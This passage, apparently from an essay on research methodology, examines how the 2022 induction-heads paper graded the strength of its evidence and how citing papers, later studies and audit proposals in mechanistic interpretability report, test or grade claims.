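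They are less accurate about the models. They write that the 2022 paper studied "small attention-only models (1-3 layers)", but it covered 34 models, many of them with MLPs and the largest with 13 billion parameters. Their description fits only the table column with the strongest evidence, so a reader would not learn that the paper made a weaker case for large models. Their wording also gets firmer. In the introduction, they write that researchers "hypothesized" the role of induction heads, but in the background section they call it "the mechanism behind ICL" (in-context learning).

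Other researchers preserved different parts of the claim:

- Bansal and colleagues call it a hypothesis and correctly give both the measure and the upper limit of 13 billion parameters.
- Crosbie and Shutova write of "initial evidence" that induction heads "might be" a mechanism, and define in-context learning by the fall in loss.
- In the abstract of *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, the heads "may be critical for in-context learning", with no measure given.
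- Şahin and colleagues keep the word "hypothesized" but extend the claim to a wide range of abilities.
- Sabry and Belz mention a link to "pattern-matching tasks", which is not what the tables graded.
- Saldaña Ulloa drops the hedge and writes that the heads "underwrite much of emergent in-context learning".

None of these descriptions includes a grade or separates "some" from "majority". Seven papers are not a representative sample, but these repeated the original paper's hedges more often than the grades in its table. That is unsurprising, since a word like "might" fits into a citing sentence more easily than a six-cell table does.

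### Which grades look right?

A grade describes the evidence available at the time, so a claim with a "medium" could turn out to be false without the grade having been a mistake. With that caution, this is how the six grades look against the later evidence about the score:

| Models | Sub-claim | 2022 strength | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small attention-only** | Some | Strong | Right |
| **Small attention-only** | Majority | Strong | Unchallenged, but these studies did not retest it |
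| **Small with MLPs** | Some | Strong | Probably right, despite one null result |
| **Small with MLPs** | Majority | Medium | Looks too high |
| **Large models** | Some | Medium | Right for 2022; the evidence is now stronger |
| **Large models** | Majority | Medium | Plausible near 1 billion parameters, untested at 13 billion |

The judgement on "majority" in small models with MLPs is the least secure, because it rests on one null result and the 2022 paper's own description of its evidence as "only suggestive". As models get larger, the effect of induction heads on the score seems to move closer to that of function vector heads, which is a reason not to extrapolate from models with a billion parameters to the largest, with 13 billion. If the bottom row of the table were about few-shot learning, "medium" would be too high, given what Yin and Steinhardt found in models above a billion parameters.

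Later experiments cannot show whether Olsson and colleagues were calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often such claims turn out to be right. They attached no probabilities to their grades, so there is no expected success rate for "medium" claims. There are also too few claims. Even if all three "strong" claims are true, a researcher whose "strong" claims were right only 70% of the time would get all three right about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The chance of such a researcher getting every claim right would fall below 5% only with nine or more claims.

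Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the claims are independent. Each "majority" claim implies the matching "some" claim, and all six cells depend on the same measure and overlapping experiments, so a flaw in the measure could affect every row. Testing calibration would take many graded claims from different research groups, defined clearly enough for someone else to decide which had turned out to be true.

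## How widely has the practice been imitated?

No such collection of graded claims exists yet, and nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers grade their own evidence, so the examples below can't show how common the practice is. To imitate the 2022 tables fully, authors would state their claims separately, grade the evidence for each one, and specify which models each grade covers. Papers like that are hard to find, and the closest match leaves out much of the format.

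### The closest match

Yin and Steinhardt, who compared induction heads with function vector heads, list five findings in a table near the start of their paper. A tick marks a finding that their experiments directly show, and a tilde (~) marks a conjecture suggested by the results.

| Finding | Mark | Role in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of head are distinct | ✓ | Context |
| Heads' scores for the two roles are correlated | ✓ | Context |
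| Removing function vector heads harms few-shot accuracy more | ✓ | Main finding |
| Some function vector heads develop from induction heads | ✓ | Main finding |
| Function vector heads do more complex or abstract computations | ~ | Speculation |

As in the 2022 summary, the table lists the claims one at a time and distinguishes what the authors have shown from what they only suspect. It also gives the section where each finding appears. Its caption doesn't mention the 2022 paper, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

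Yin and Steinhardt's table has no separate columns for different model sizes. It gives the finding about few-shot accuracy a single tick for all 12 models. Their introduction also calls the difference between the two kinds of head consistent across all 12, but they write elsewhere that the two had similar effects in the smallest model. If they had used columns for model size, as the 2022 paper did, they would have had to decide what to enter for small models.

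They also don't record what kind of evidence supports each claim. They removed heads to show that function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, and tracked scores during training to show that some heads change roles. Olsson and colleagues would presumably have labelled the first kind of evidence "causal" and the second "correlational", but here both claims get the same tick.

A table like this covers only the claims chosen for it. The paper's abstract ends with the speculation that induction helps models learn "the more complex FV mechanism" (FV stands for function vector), but the table has no row for that speculation. The abstract also presents the mechanism's greater complexity as fact, though the table marks it as a conjecture.

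### Other ways to label or test claims

Some researchers label something other than the strength of the evidence. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 language model architecture, separates predictions its authors registered before running their main experiments from analyses they added during revision. This makes it harder to present a pattern noticed afterwards as a successful prediction, which grading the strength of evidence does not prevent. The authors also repeated many of their tests on a second dataset, and ended up restricting one result to the dataset where they first found it.

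*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets an evidence standard for claims about how models explain their own behaviour. Under it, a failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because an intervention elsewhere in the model might still reveal the effect. A label like this would have made the blank cells in the 2022 tables less ambiguous.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a statistical procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. It has three stages:

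1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the claimed mechanism, registers it, and tests it on models that played no part in forming the claim.
2. **Intervene.** The researcher alters the mechanism, with controls, and checks whether larger alterations have larger effects.
3. **Validate.** The researcher tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without readjusting any settings.

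Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple design much older than the transformer. In a blind test on 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed the thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance.

A test like this can clearly refute a hypothesis, whereas it is hard to say what would show that a "medium" rating was wrong. But the procedure is for claims about whole populations of models, and training hundreds of large language models to test one claim would be far too expensive.

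### What have audits found?

Existing audits measure related practices. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions that a causal conclusion depends on. For example, a researcher might remove a head and find that the model gets worse at a task. To conclude that the head was doing the task, the researcher must assume, among other things, that removing it did not disrupt an unrelated part of the model.

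Lin and Liu chose ten papers from different branches of the field, and one person coded them all. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None had a test that could have proved its causal claim false, though three had a partial substitute. In five papers, the researchers treated a good score on some measure, such as how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it were enough to support a causal claim.

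Two of the ten are later Anthropic papers, "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) and "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024). Both describe attempts to break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Lin and Liu coded both the same way: causal claims only implicit in the abstract, no stated assumptions, no test that could falsify the claim, and scores used in place of assumptions.

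These codes don't show whether Anthropic kept grading its claims. A paper could add an evidence table without changing its codes, because writing "strong, causal" in a cell doesn't tell readers what the causal conclusion assumes. A paper could also list every assumption without grading any of its claims.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again reported that none had a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. Abstracts seldom show which sections a paper has, so this result adds little to their earlier result from the ten papers. Even that result can't be generalized to the whole field, because Lin and Liu picked the ten deliberately.

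The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions at least in part. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of the papers. Lin and Liu take the low kappa as further support for their proposal, arguing that clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognize. That may be true, but unclear coding rules or the lack of full texts could also explain the disagreement.

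Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, came closer to what the 2022 tables were for. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each claim with the evidence behind it. Both went on a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association:** two things occur together.
- **Intervention:** changing one thing changes the other, on average.
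- **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, the outcome would have been different if something else had been changed.

A researcher may be able to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse a request, which shows an association between the two. If the researcher writes that the model "computes" refusal there, readers may take the word as a claim about causes.

Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. They call this a pilot study, and the result depends heavily on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". Still, the kind-of-evidence label in the 2022 tables addresses this problem, because a reader who sees "correlational" next to a claim is less likely to mistake it for a causal result, whatever verb the claim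 uses.

### Should someone else do the grading?

Authors can only grade the evidence that exists when they publish. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that other researchers keep reviewing papers afterwards, on a shared platform for criticisms, replications and negative results. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network did the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

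On the platform, users could link a claim to anything it depends on, even a single graph in another paper, and mark each link as weak or strong. If an assumption proved false, the system would downgrade the claims that relied on it and alert people following those claims. Such a system could have linked the mechanistic grades in the 2022 paper to the 2021 analysis of a two-layer model, then flagged those grades when the software bug in that analysis was discovered.

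Lan and colleagues would let AI agents trace long chains of claims and suggest scores, with people checking the results. They stress that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Their platform also depends on active users, which they admit they don't yet have.

The website Mechanistic Validity already grades other people's claims. Its page on verdicts, which names medicine's GRADE system as one of its models, defines five tiers:

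| Tier | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| **2** | Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism matters more than disrupting random parts |
| **3** | Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can produce the behaviour largely by itself, and the effect is specific to it |
| **4** | Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
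| **5** | Validated | The account is complete within a stated scope |

Unlike the 2022 strength ratings, these tiers have definitions and conditions for moving a claim up or down. Olsson and colleagues rated each cell by its strongest argument, but here a claim can rank no higher than its weakest essential type of evidence allows. A claim can't leave the bottom tier until someone has disrupted the mechanism and measured the effect. By that rule, the 2022 paper's main hypothesis would have been only "Proposed", because there were no ablations on large models.

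The site applies its own system inconsistently. It lists induction heads as an example of both tier 3 and tier 4. This might be because a claim has to meet the requirements of tier 3 to reach tier 4. But the case study of induction heads gives them only a partial pass on calibration (here, checking a measurement against a reference point), and the page on verdicts requires a full pass for tier 3, so a strict reader would put them in tier 2.

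The order of the tiers is also inconsistent. On the page about types of validity, "Triangulated" ranks below "Mechanistically supported". According to that page, no published interpretability paper has reached "Validated", but the index of case studies lists two claims at that tier.

The site's main pages name no author or organization, so its verdict on induction heads deserves little weight. The verdict also concerns a narrower claim, that these heads copy from repeated sequences, and does not settle whether they account for most in-context learning in large models. The site's definitions are more useful than its verdicts, because other researchers can apply them without trusting whoever wrote them.

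### Why might authors not grade their claims?

Nobody seems to have asked interpretability researchers why they don't print evidence tables, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that grades look subjective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for ways to validate explanations "that do not depend on researcher intuition", and a grade of "medium" with no definition depends heavily on intuition. Definitions would help, but Lin and Liu's coders often disagreed even with written rules.

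Incentives probably matter too. Lan and colleagues argue that researchers gain little prestige from checking existing work, because they are under pressure to publish new papers. They mean checking other people's results, but grading one's own may be even less attractive. An author who prints "weak" next to a main claim gives peer reviewers an easy reason to reject the paper. Anthropic published the 2022 paper on its own website, so Olsson and colleagues didn't face that risk.

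Many papers may also have little use for the format. Olsson and colleagues needed columns because their evidence varied so much between small and large models. A table for a study of one behaviour in one model would have a single column, and a sentence could give the same information.

Other researchers would prefer numerical measures. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit explains, much as statisticians report the share of variance that a regression explains. This could suit the "majority" row of the 2022 table, which is already about a share. But according to the same review, the field has no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is complete.

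Scoring evidence numerically still requires judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions, including how faithful and how stable their explanations are. It concedes that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. *Mechanistic Validity* rejects a single score because a figure such as 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence has.

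A score can also depend on choices that readers never see. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports thousands of defensible analyses of the same model on the same task. Pairs of these analyses led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a broad set of components in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to a small set in late layers. Any one analysis could have produced a precise score for its own claim, but an author who had seen them all would have had good reason to grade the evidence "weak".

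Lin and Liu acknowledge two objections that apply to any reporting standard: formal disclosure may be premature, and authors might fill in the required sections mechanically. Evidence tables carry the second risk too, since an author could write "medium" everywhere, much as Olsson and colleagues did for co-occurrence.

Lin and Liu argue for disclosure by pointing to economics, where researchers normally state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Stating them gave critics something specific to challenge, though it did not end disputes over causes. Printed grades help critics in the same way. Readers would have found it much harder to question the puzzling "strong, mechanistic" grade for small models with MLPs if Olsson and colleagues had written only that their evidence was preliminary.
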